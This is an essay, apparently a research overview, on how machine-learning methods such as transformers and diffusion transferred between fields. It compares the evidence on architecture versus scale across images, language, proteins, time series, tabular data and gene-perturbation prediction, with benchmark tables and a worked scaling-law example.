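| | LLaDA 8B | LLaMA3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
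|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Diffusion | Next token | Next token |
| Training tokens | 2.3 trillion | 15 trillion | 18 trillion |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.9 | 65.4 | 74.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.7 | 53.1 | 85.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 72.5 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 33.5 | 34.2 | 57.9 |
| MBPP (code) | 38.2 | 47.4 | 74.9 |

LLaDA roughly matched LLaMA3 with less than a sixth as much training text. But Qwen2.5, which was already available, beat LLaDA on all five tests. Qwen2.5's scores come from another publication, so small differences may not mean much. Nie and colleagues think LLaDA's strength in mathematics, like its weakness elsewhere, probably came from the choice of training data. In a more controlled experiment, they trained diffusion and ordinary models on the same data. Diffusion kept up overall on six tasks, though the team lacked the resources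 to train the ordinary model at the largest scale.

They also tested LLaDA on the "reversal curse", the tendency of language models to learn a fact in one direction only. Given a line from a famous Chinese poem, a model had to supply the next line or the previous one. GPT-4o got 82.7% right going forwards and 34.3% going backwards, while LLaDA got 48.8% and 42.4%. LLaDA scored higher than GPT-4o going backwards, but the gap between its own two scores was smaller mainly because it did so much worse going forwards.

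### Speed without a lead in quality

The commercial case for diffusion language models rests on speed. The start-up Inception introduced the first commercial one, Mercury, in 2025. Stefano Ermon, who had helped develop score matching for images in 2019, was among its authors. *Posterior Refinement* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind presented its own experiment, Gemini Diffusion, also in 2025.

In February 2026 Inception followed with Mercury 2, which works through a problem before answering. According to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, the company claims 1,009 tokens a second and a total response time of 1.7 seconds, compared with 14.4 for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Inception says the quality is comparable to other models built for speed, a lower standard than the best models available. These are the company's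 own figures, and response times also depend on hardware and how much each model writes.

Google's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, can be compared more closely with an ordinary model because Google built it from one, Gemma 4. It corrupts text with random words and works on blocks of 256 tokens. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, claim that it runs up to four times as fast on graphics processors. Van Weelie (2026), in *Google releases DiffusionGemma 26B-A4B*, reports that it scores a few points lower on benchmarks.

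The speed advantage is greatest when a processor serves only a few users, because it then spends much of its time fetching weights from memory while arithmetic capacity sits idle. Working on many tokens at once uses that capacity. A busy data centre already fills it with other users' requests. Pulse 2.0's *Google Introduces DiffusionGemma, Delivering Up To 4x Faster Text Generation* reports Google's caution that large cloud services may still do better with ordinary models.

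NVIDIA reports that its Nemotron Diffusion models produce two to eight times the output of comparable ordinary models, with similar quality. Kuleshov and colleagues, who describe these results, are optimistic about diffusion language models, and Kuleshov has ties to Inception. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet trained one on the scale of the leading ordinary models. They also say that a model may give a good answer when it generates slowly and a worse one when it generates fast.

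Researchers still disagree about training efficiency. An early study found that masked diffusion needed 16 times as much computation to predict text equally well. Nie and colleagues object that how well a model predicts text is only loosely related to its performance on real tasks, and Kuleshov and colleagues say that later work has made training more efficient. The preference for masking over Gaussian noise may also change. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) claims that continuous diffusion, which uses Gaussian noise, remains competitive with discrete methods such as masking as models grow.

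### Did later transfers come faster?

Diffusion took just over five years to go from the 2015 paper to the image model of June 2020. Counting from that model gives these lags:

| Field | Result | Date | Time since June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Diffusion Policy | March 2023 | 2 years 9 months |
| Protein design | RFdiffusion | July 2023 | 3 years 1 month |
| Weather | GenCast | December 2023 | 3 years 6 months |
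| Molecular complexes | AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | 3 years 11 months |
| Text, for speed | Mercury | June 2025 | 5 years |
| Text, for quality | None yet | – | more than 6 years |

The two molecular results are dated by journal publication, which usually comes months after the work is finished, so the order of the first three means little. All the lags are measured from the same starting date, so the longer lags for later arrivals don't show that transfers were slowing down.

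Some evidence suggests that success with images led researchers to apply diffusion in other fields. Watson and colleagues cite photorealistic image generators as a reason for trying it on proteins. Teams could also borrow techniques that already worked. RFdiffusion and DiffusionGemma, for example, both use self-conditioning, which passes information from one denoising step to the next.

But text is a strong counterexample, because the transfer was slow even though researchers looked into it early. Ho himself co-wrote a paper on diffusion for discrete data in 2021, a year after the image model, and other groups published text versions in 2022. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, diffusion models for text began to match ordinary language models only in 2024, and only at small scale.

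Diffusion was slow to reach text partly because text is discrete, but that is probably not the whole explanation. Kuleshov and colleagues say that discrete diffusion was first used at large scale on proteins, which are also discrete sequences. They point out that proteins have less of a natural left-to-right order than text, so the usual method of generating sequences in that order has less of an advantage. In text, diffusion had to compete with the most heavily developed models in AI. The strength of the existing method seems to explain the lags at least as well as how hard people were looking, though there are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

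The teams express little surprise in their papers. Watson and colleagues say they had reasoned that a structure prediction network would help, and Abramson and colleagues describe diffusion as a way to simplify their system. The abstracts of *Diffusion Policy* and *GenCast* report large gains without calling them unexpected. Nie and colleagues come closest to expressing surprise when they call LLaDA "remarkably" competitive, but they also argue that language abilities should never have depended on predicting the next word. All the teams wrote after seeing their results, so their papers are weak evidence of how confident they were beforehand.

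## How much of the gain came from the architecture

When an architecture moves to a new field, other things usually change at the same time. The Vision Transformer and Codex were trained on huge datasets, and AlphaFold 2 used new training methods. Isolating what the architecture contributed requires giving the old design the same data, computing power and training. Few teams did this at the time, but others have since run several such comparisons. The old designs mostly did better than their reputation suggested, except in language.

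### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) made the best-known case for giving the architecture little credit. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, massive search beat methods built on human understanding of the game in 1997, and Go followed a similar pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those that relied on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. He argued that built-in knowledge helps at first, but that its benefits level off while computing power keeps getting cheaper.

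Sutton's argument extends easily to transformers, though he does not discuss them. Researchers regularly get much more computing power, and the winning design is whichever one keeps improving as they use more of it. Several designs may do this, in which case the transformer spread because people had already learnt to train very large ones, and another scalable design would have done about as well with the same investment.

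In the essay, published 19 months before ViT, Sutton named convolution among the few assumptions still built into modern vision systems. His argument therefore allows two predictions about images. If the design with fewer assumptions always wins in the end, transformers should pull ahead of convolutional networks as data and computing power grow. If both designs are general enough to use the extra resources, they should stay level.

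### Giving convolution the same training

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained the convolutional network ResNet-50 much as DeiT's designers had trained their transformer, for longer and on heavily altered pictures. They then changed the network step by step, without adding attention, to resemble Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the picture. They called the result ConvNeXt.

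| Step | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.1 |
| Train it like an image transformer | 78.8 |
| Redistribute the layers and cut the input into patches | 79.5 |
| Filter each channel separately and widen the network | 80.5 |
| Rearrange each block and enlarge the filters to 7 × 7 | 80.6 |
| Use fewer activation and rescaling steps, and rescale differently | 81.5 |
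| Shrink the picture in separate layers | 82.0 |
| Swin-T, for comparison | 81.3 |

Better training alone closed 2.7 points of the 5.2-point gap between the old ResNet-50 and Swin-T, and later design changes closed the rest. Liu and colleagues took all of those design changes from image transformers, although researchers had already tried each one separately in convolutional networks. The network did well without attention, the one major component of image transformers they left out.

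ConvNeXt also performed about as well as transformers at larger sizes. After pre-training on 14 million pictures, its large version scored 87.5%, against 87.3% for a Swin model that needed slightly more computation per picture. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt ConvNeXt with the layout of a plain ViT, it scored within 0.2 points of ViT at all three sizes they tried. Leads this small are weak evidence that ConvNeXt is better, especially since they had kept the changes that raised its score and had not searched for improvements to Swin in the same way.

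### A network with neither attention nor convolution

Many of the researchers who developed ViT, including Dosovitskiy and the transformer's co-inventor Uszkoreit, soon tested whether image models needed attention. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) cut each picture into patches and put the patches' vectors in a table with one row per patch. One small feed-forward network processes each row, and so handles one patch at a time. Another processes each column, combining the same entry from every patch. Mixer combines patches using the same trained weights for every picture, whereas attention calculates for each picture how much one patch should draw on another.

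After pre-training on JFT-300M, the largest Mixer scored 87.94% on ImageNet and the largest ViT scored 88.55%. Mixer took less than half as much computing time to train and ran about 2.5 times as fast. Attention's advantage over this simpler alternative shrank as the data grew. The "Large" ViT led the "Large" Mixer by 4.4 points after training on ImageNet alone, 1.6 after pre-training on ImageNet-21k and 0.8 after pre-training on JFT-300M.

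Tolstikhin and colleagues showed that attention is replaceable in image recognition, but their model, Mixer, keeps most of the rest of the transformer design, including ViT's patches, the same kind of feed-forward block, and the connections that add each step's input back to its output.

### The rematch at full scale

*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of Sutton's two predictions. The team pre-trained NFNet, a family of purely convolutional networks published at about the same time as the first ViT papers, on about 4 billion labelled pictures. They left the architecture alone and tuned a few settings, such as the learning rate. Compute below is in thousands of core-hours on TPU-v4, a Google chip.

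| System | Type | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pre-training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3 | 110 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2 | 120 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3 | 130 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45 | 280 |

NFNet reached 90.4% after one more change to the fine-tuning. The best NFNet trained without extra data scored 86.8%, so data and computing power added more than 3 points, while the choice between convolution and attention made a difference of a few tenths at most. Smith and colleagues concluded that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson" and that there was no strong evidence that pre-trained ViTs were superior in a fair comparison.

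The comparison is fair but not exact. The transformers had trained on 3 billion pictures instead of 4 billion, Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' training compute from their speed, and NFNet's designers had optimised it for this chip. These differences could easily shift the compute figures by 10 or 20%, but they could hardly hide a large advantage for attention.

This also means that ViT's original saving in computation, though real, was not a general property of attention. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had measured it only against variants of ResNet.

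Changes that leave attention in place can improve results as much. *Patch n' Pack* (2023) reports that a ViT variant matched the top standard ViT with a quarter of the computation, mainly because packing images of different sizes together let it train on many more of them. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021) found that changing how the weights were adjusted during training made both ViT and Mixer more accurate on new images.

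*CoAtNet* (2021) reports that its hybrid of convolution and attention scored 88.56% on ImageNet, practically the same as ViT-Huge, which had trained on 23 times as much data. The hybrid's built-in assumptions about images seem to have partly replaced data, which suggests that the design still matters for researchers with small datasets.

### Proteins

Proteins look like a harder case for convolution, because amino acids far apart in the chain can touch in the folded shape. CARP is a protein language model built from convolutions instead of attention. *From machine learning to multimodal models*, a review of enzyme design methods, reports that CARP was competitive with transformers in pre-training and competitive or sometimes better in later tests, which included predicting structure and the effects of mutations. *Improving viral annotation with artificial intelligence* notes that CARP can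 also handle longer proteins than transformers can, because its computation grows only in proportion to sequence length.

Convolution can help inside a protein transformer too. *Deciphering “the language of nature”* tested MutFormer, a transformer with added convolutions, against a version without them. MutFormer's accuracy at its pre-training task was 54.5% higher, presumably in relative terms. It also beat a convolution-free version with two more transformer layers and 10 million more parameters, so size alone does not explain the gain.

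These results are about models that read sequences. They don't settle how much attention contributed to AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind's ablations did not include a convolutional version. The enzyme review says researchers still need to separate the effect of a protein model's architecture from the effect of its training task.

### Adversarial networks at scale

For image generation, the comparison is between two training methods, since diffusion is not an architecture. By 2022, diffusion models could generate images from text. The adversarial networks they had displaced mostly could not, but they were also much smaller. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) describes GigaGAN, an adversarial network with 1 billion parameters. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, its FID (a measure of image quality where lower is better) was 9.09, better than those of the diffusion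 models DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. It generated an image in 0.13 seconds.

This was not a controlled comparison, because the models differed in training data, image resolution and the network that encoded the text description. The GigaGAN paper also warned that its result might be an unusual case in which FID does not reflect image quality, and claimed only that the model was competitive.

A second attempt, *StyleGAN-T* (2023), had more mixed results. It trained an adversarial network on 250 million captioned pictures. At 64 × 64 pixels, the network matched or beat the leading diffusion models. At 256 × 256, its FID nearly doubled, while the diffusion model eDiff-I improved from 7.60 to 6.95. Scale therefore explains a good part of diffusion's lead over the older adversarial networks, but perhaps not all of it at higher resolutions.

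### Recurrent networks and transformers

The case for crediting the transformer's design is strongest in language. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on the same text and compared models with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later words. One would expect this, because an LSTM keeps only a running summary of the preceding text.

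Equal numbers of parameters don't mean equal computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the designs by the computation they needed to reach the same loss. They trained both on web text, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, they fitted a power law to the rest:

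loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*<sup>−*a*</sup>

Here *C* is the amount of computation used in training, *A* sets the level of the curve, and *a* determines how quickly the loss falls as *C* grows. They found *a* = 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

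They also trained a transformer without four later refinements, such as newer position vectors. Its exponent was 0.089, so most of the difference from the LSTM does not depend on those refinements. Earlier researchers had reported that exponents changed little between architectures, though one speech study had found steeper curves for transformers than for LSTMs.

The comparison may have been unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer version, which beat the two-layer one in their tests, and trained it by passing error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time. But their passages were only 128 tokens long, which should have limited the weakness that Kaplan and colleagues had found. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search for good settings might narrow the gap.

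### How a steeper curve becomes a jump

When two designs have different exponents, steady progress can look sudden. Take two invented designs whose error falls smoothly with computing power *C*, in some small unit:

old design: error = 10 × *C*<sup>−0.1</sup>

new design: error = 20 × *C*<sup>−0.15</sup>

The new design starts with twice the error but improves faster. On a graph with logarithmic scales, both curves are straight lines, and the new one is steeper. They cross where the errors are equal:

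20 × *C*<sup>−0.15</sup> = 10 × *C*<sup>−0.1</sup>

Dividing both sides by 10 and multiplying by *C*<sup>0.15</sup> gives *C*<sup>0.05</sup> = 2, so *C* = 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. The old design needs (√*C* / 1,024) times as much computing power to match the new design's error at a given *C*.

| Computing power | Error, old design | Error, new design | Multiple of computing power the old design needs to match the new |
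|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 1.3 | 0.9 | 31 |
| 1 trillion | 0.6 | 0.3 | 977 |

A small laboratory that compares the designs at 1,000 units of computing finds that the new one has about 40% more error and reasonably drops it. Everyone keeps using the old design until a large laboratory tries the new one at a billion units and gets an error of 0.9, instead of the 1.3 expected from the old design. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that computing budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the old design would have needed another 2.4 years to reach the same error, so the new design appears in the record as a sudden gain of 2.4 years.

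Neither curve has a break. If the field had switched designs where the curves cross, the record would not have jumped, and the yearly fall in error would have changed from 13% to 19%. The jump happened because budgets took almost five years to grow from a million units to a billion, and nobody tested the new design at scale in that time. The size of such a jump therefore depends partly on how late people adopt the new design.

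ViT's results on small and large image datasets followed this pattern, although the crossing was between particular models, and later convolutional networks kept up with ViT. The LSTM and transformer curves did not cross in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Extending their fits downwards puts the crossing near 10<sup>13</sup> operations, about a thousandth of the smallest compute budget in the fits. A researcher comparing the two on a small compute budget would have seen that the transformer was better, but could easily have missed how large its advantage would become.

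### How far the curves can be extended

The crossing point is very sensitive to the exponents. In the invented example, if the exponents differed by 0.04 instead of 0.05, the curves would cross at 34 million units instead of 1 million. Extending real curves upwards has the same problem.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fits to the amounts of computation used in 2023, roughly 100,000 times more than in their experiments. They estimate that replacing LSTMs with transformers had by then cut the computation needed for a given loss by a factor of 352, and that all the improvements they could account for had together cut it by a factor of 3,360. When they made the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, holding the fit fixed at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, that total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier abstract of the same paper gave the total as 6,930. The experiments provide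 good evidence that transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with computation within the range tested, but the factors for large models are little more than informed guesses.

The result also depends on the choice of recurrent network. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) tested a redesigned LSTM and found that it reached a lower training loss than transformers with the same computing power. Its advantage grew with the length of the text, because its computation grows only in proportion to length. If this holds for the largest models, transformers were better than the LSTMs available in 2017, but not better than recurrent networks in general.

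### Evidence from ablations

The thousands of ablations that researchers publish offer another way to examine whether design matters. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, collected 935 of them from 161 papers. In 568 cases, researchers removed a component. Performance fell in 68% of these, hardly changed in 19% and improved in 13%. In another 154 cases, they replaced a component with something simpler, and performance fell in 72% of those.

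Spiro is an independent researcher and the paper's only author. He collected 140 of the ablations by hand and used a language model, Claude Sonnet, to extract the other 795. None of the changes in the hand-collected set improved performance, compared with 15.3% in the automated set. Spiro argues that collecting by hand missed the improvements, but extraction errors could also explain part of the difference. The percentages also cover only the ablations that researchers chose to publish, and researchers have a reason to publish ones showing that their new component helps.

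Even perfect ablation figures would not show whether another design could have done as well. An ablation usually removes one part from a system whose other parts and settings suit it. Mixer instead replaced attention and retrained the whole network, and lost only 0.6 points at the largest scale. A system can therefore have good substitutes even when most of its parts are useful.

Small design choices can matter a lot in small models. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach looked at speedruns, in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Changes to components such as activation functions seemed to contribute more than any other kind of improvement, but the breakdown is rough because he used Claude to divide up the credit.

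### Decisive in language, replaceable in images

The transformer's advantage over the LSTMs of its day is probably too large for better training to explain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at a factor of 77 for the computing budgets of 2017, and cite other estimates between 20 and 60. Most of the later refinements they tested each reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Sutton's argument is largely compatible with the architectural explanation in this case. He argued that methods win if they keep improving with more computing power, and the scaling exponent measures how well a design does that. LSTMs also learn from data with few built-in assumptions, but their predictions improved more slowly than the transformer's as computing power increased.

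In image recognition, the second prediction from Sutton's argument was more accurate. Attention and convolution still performed equally well at the largest scale tested, and more data mattered far more than the choice between them. CARP suggests that attention can also be replaced in protein language models, though there is less evidence for this.

Later comparisons between old and new architectures probably favor the old ones somewhat. Researchers have more reason to publish a comparison when the old design catches up, and by then they can copy features from the new one, as they did for ConvNeXt. A convolutional network that matched transformers in 2022 therefore does not prove that the field would have reached that performance without them. NFNet is better evidence because its design already existed when ViT was new and mainly lacked a comparable training budget.

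Developers may have a reason to choose the transformer even when another architecture is equally accurate. Smith and colleagues point out that it lets them use similar components for different kinds of data. A company that already trains large language models can reuse much of its software and experience for pictures, a saving that ImageNet scores don't measure.

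## Transfers that failed or came late

Nearly all the transfers described so far produced leading results, which is largely why they are well known. This selection bias makes transfers look more reliable and easier to foresee than they were.

Suppose that in 2018 an enthusiast predicted that transformers would take over 20 fields, a sceptic predicted that they would take over none, and transformers eventually took over five of the 20. In a history of only those five fields, the enthusiast would appear to have been right every time and the sceptic wrong every time, even though the sceptic was right about 15 of the 20 fields.

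A failed transfer can also look like a success for years if nobody tunes and tests the older methods. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, examined foundation models (large models pre-trained on broad data for reuse on many tasks) in genomics, satellite imaging and time series. Many of the papers they read compared new foundation models only with other foundation models, which they call a "comparison echo chamber".

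### Time series

A time series is a list of measurements in order of time, such as hourly electricity use. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers published a string of transformers specialised for forecasting such series far ahead, and reported steady gains. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared five of them with models so simple that they called them embarrassing. In the most basic one, every forecast value is a weighted sum of past values:

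forecast = *W* × past values

To forecast 96 values from the previous 336, *W* needs 96 × 336 = 32,256 weights. A variant called DLinear splits the series into a smooth trend and a remainder, forecasts each in this way and adds the results. The table gives the mean squared error for forecasts of 96 steps, with FEDformer, the best of the five transformers on these datasets:

| Dataset | DLinear | FEDformer | Repeat the last value |
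|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Road traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |

Across nine datasets, the linear models usually had 20–50% less error than FEDformer. On exchange rates, even repeating the last value beat every transformer. The linear models were given a longer history, but most of the transformers did not improve when Zeng and colleagues gave them a longer one too.

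Zeng and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons had obscured this because the older methods forecast one step at a time and fed each forecast back in, so their errors accumulated, while most of the transformers forecast all the steps at once. They also argued that attention suits words better than measurements. Attention alone ignores an item's place in the sequence, and without that place a single temperature reading means little, while a word still means something.

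The main reply came within months, when Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) introduced PatchTST in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*. PatchTST uses patches, as the Vision Transformer does. Each token covers 16 time steps and a new one starts every 8 steps, so 336 steps become 42 tokens. PatchTST also processes each series separately, whereas earlier transformers had mixed all the series at each time step. On the traffic data, its error was 0.367, compared with 0.410 for DLinear and 0.597 for FEDformer with the same amount of history.

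*A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) credits the patches with refuting the superiority of linear models. The traffic results only partly support this. The new transformer had an error of 0.397 without patches when the series were kept separate. Patches therefore account for 0.03 of the 0.23 improvement over FEDformer, though they also made training 22 times faster.

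The argument continued after PatchTST. According to *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026), a later linear model called FITS matches PatchTST on the standard benchmarks with only 10,000 to 50,000 parameters. Xu and colleagues revived an older method, autoregression, which forecasts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. A popular automated version usually looks back at most about five steps. When Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512, the average error over 28 tasks fell from 0.896 to 0.551. A foundation model with 385 million parameters had an error of 0.550, and the best foundation model had an error of 0.538.

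The benchmarks probably helped the linear models, because they included electricity use and traffic, which have strong daily cycles. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) found that linear models learn regular cycles well but struggle when a series has no cycle or when cycles differ between series.

More recent tests favour transformers pre-trained on many time series and applied to new ones without further training. On the 100 tasks of *fev-bench* (2025), every pre-trained model was substantially more accurate than the best statistical and task-specific models. The leader was Amazon's Chronos-2, a transformer with 120 million parameters. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy as the average percentage improvement over repeating the last seasonal cycle, and on that scale the model is 11.8 points ahead of the best task-specific model. It learnt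 how series affect one another from artificial data, because large collections of real data mostly contain single series.

This looks like a real lead, about eight years after the transformer paper. However, Oleksandr Shchur helped create both Chronos-2 and the benchmark. The competing models that Ansari and colleagues name include PatchTST but not DLinear or the tuned autoregression. Pre-trained models may also have been trained on some of the test data, a problem that *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) addresses.

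### Tables

Most business and medical data comes in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and columns of different kinds, such as age, postcode and blood pressure. The usual tool is a collection of decision trees, which sort rows by yes-or-no questions such as "is age above 60?". Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it.

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared three tree-based methods with four neural networks, two of them transformers. The study used 45 tables, limited the training data to 10,000 rows and tried about 400 settings per method on each table. The tree-based methods did better regardless of how many settings each method could try.

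They then altered the tables to find out why:

- Smoothing out sudden changes in the training answers made the trees much worse but hardly affected the networks, which suggests that the networks had been missing those changes all along.
- Many columns contained little useful information. Removing the least useful half barely affected the trees, whereas useless columns hurt simple networks more.
- Simple networks learn about equally well if someone replaces age and income with two mixtures of them. Trees don't, because they ask about one column at a time. This helps the trees, since the original columns usually mean more than mixtures do.

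Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) reversed the result on small tables with TabPFN, a transformer they described in *Nature* in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They trained it on about 100 million artificial tables. A program made each table by drawing a random network of causes and effects, passing random numbers through it and recording some of the values as columns. TabPFN learnt to fill in hidden answers using the rows with visible answers. Given a whole real table, it predicts the missing answers in one pass without adjusting its weights.

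The layers also had to change. Each cell of the table has its own vector, which the layers update using first the other cells in its row and then those in its column. The order of a table's rows and columns shouldn't affect the result, and with this design it hardly does.

The main test covered 57 datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. Scores were scaled so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. TabPFN averaged 0.939 on classification, and CatBoost, the strongest tree-based method, averaged 0.752. With tuning, they averaged 0.952 and 0.822. This scaling can make small differences in accuracy look large, but TabPFN won on most datasets and also beat the tree-based methods on Grinsztajn and colleagues' benchmark. It needed 2.8 seconds on average for a classification dataset, while the other methods were tuned for up to four hours.

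Hollmann and colleagues warned that trees would probably still do better on larger tables and on numerical predictions with many sudden changes. Later tests largely support the warning about size. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found in *TabArena* that foundation models led on small datasets, and that ordinary networks had caught up with trees when developers tuned them and combined several versions.

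*Beyond IID* (2026) points to selection bias in the benchmarks, which mostly contain tasks that suit tabular foundation models. It adds harder tasks, such as predicting outcomes at a hospital absent from the training data. On 142 datasets, foundation models did well up to 100,000 rows, but tree-based models and conventional networks led on larger tables and on tables with groups not seen in training. A clinical comparison, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, reports no advantage for the newer models.

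The first TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows, and the September 2026 version can handle a million. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that makes the model, ranks the new version first overall on the harder benchmark. Tuned conventional networks still lead on very large tables and on those that require predictions for unseen groups or later dates. Some of the people behind the benchmark work at Prior Labs, and the company used a slightly different procedure for grouped data, so independent tests would be useful.

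### Adversarial networks for text

Adversarial networks made the sharpest artificial pictures of the late 2010s but did poorly with words because of how the generator, the network that makes the pictures, learns. An opposing network scores each picture. Training calculates how that score would change if a pixel were slightly brighter and uses the result to adjust the generator's weights.

A text generator has to choose a word at each step. If an adjustment raises the probability of "roof" from 0.50 to 0.51, the generator will usually choose the same word as before, and otherwise it will switch to a completely different one. The opponent never gets a slightly different word to judge, so its calculation can't pass back through the choice to the generator. Many researchers turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards the generator for fooling its opponent. But one reward for a whole sentence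 gives little information about which words were good, whereas an ordinary language model is trained on a correct answer for every word.

Early reports of success often overlooked variety. A generator can score well on quality by repeating a few safe sentences, and an ordinary language model can do the same if its user lowers the "temperature", which makes likely words even more likely. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) compared GANs with ordinary language models at many temperatures, measuring both quality and variety. The ordinary models were reliably better, even though the researchers tried only a sixth as many settings for them.

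About six months later, *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap considerably. Its model was slightly better than an ordinary language model at keeping a whole text consistent, but worse from one word to the next. Next-word prediction is still the standard method. Diffusion, another method that began with images, partly overcame the obstacle of discrete words by hiding some of them.

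### Single-cell biology

Biologists can measure how active each gene is in a single cell. Developers have trained transformers on such measurements from millions of cells, hoping the models would learn how genes influence one another, much as language models learn how words relate. A good model could predict the effects of turning a gene up or down, which would save many experiments.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models, most of them transformers, and two other deep networks. In one dataset, a laboratory had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simplest serious rival just added the two separate effects:

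prediction = level with A + level with B − normal level

If a third gene's activity is normally 5, rises to 6 when gene A is altered and rises to 8 when gene B is altered, the prediction for altering both is 6 + 8 − 5 = 9. This formula uses no data on pairs, but all seven models had substantially larger errors. The models were also no better than a rule that always predicts no change at identifying pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For most genes, several of the models predicted nearly the same activity no matter which genes the laboratory had altered.

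The researchers also tested models whose developers say they can predict the effect of altering a gene that was never altered in the training data. None consistently beat a linear model, or even the average of the training results. The best method was a linear model pre-trained on similar experiments in another type of cell. Pre-training therefore helped when the data came from experiments that altered genes, while measurements of unaltered cells added little.

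Weak comparisons had again hidden the problem. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced one of the seven models and compared it with other methods, including another deep network called CPA. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that CPA's designers never meant it to predict the effects of unseen changes. They acknowledge that their test used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. They asked the models' original developers to review the code for the test, to guard against misusing the models.

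Other groups have found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) of Pfizer report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple method beat the best deep networks. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets. But the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on the measures used in several newer benchmarks, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

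### Would the same conditions have predicted the successes?

The failures share several plausible causes: little data, structure that is weak or changes from one dataset to the next, a strong existing method, and tokens or outputs that suit the new design badly. These conditions can help forecasting only if they were absent from the successes. The table shows where they held in both groups before the outcomes were clear. The entries are rough judgements, probably influenced by hindsight.

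| Attempt | Little data | Weak or unstable structure | Strong existing method | Poor tokens or outputs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, 2022 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Late success |
| Tables, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Late success, except on the hardest tables |
| Adversarial text, 2018 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Failure so far |
| Effects of gene changes, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Disputed |
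| Transformers for images, 2019 | Yes, in public | No | Yes | Yes | Success in 2020 |
| Attention for protein structure, 2019 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Success in 2020 |
| Diffusion for images, 2019 | No | No | Yes | No | Success in 2020–21 |
| Transformers for code, 2019 | No | No | No | No | Success by 2021 |

Someone using this checklist in 2019 would have been right about code but probably wrong about images, where three of the four conditions held. Protein structure would have looked doubtful too. All the failures had a strong existing method, but so did three of the four successes, so its presence hardly helps tell failures from successes.

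It is also hard to know in advance whether an existing method is strong. In 2021, transformers appeared well ahead in forecasting on the published evidence, because nobody had yet tested linear models fairly.

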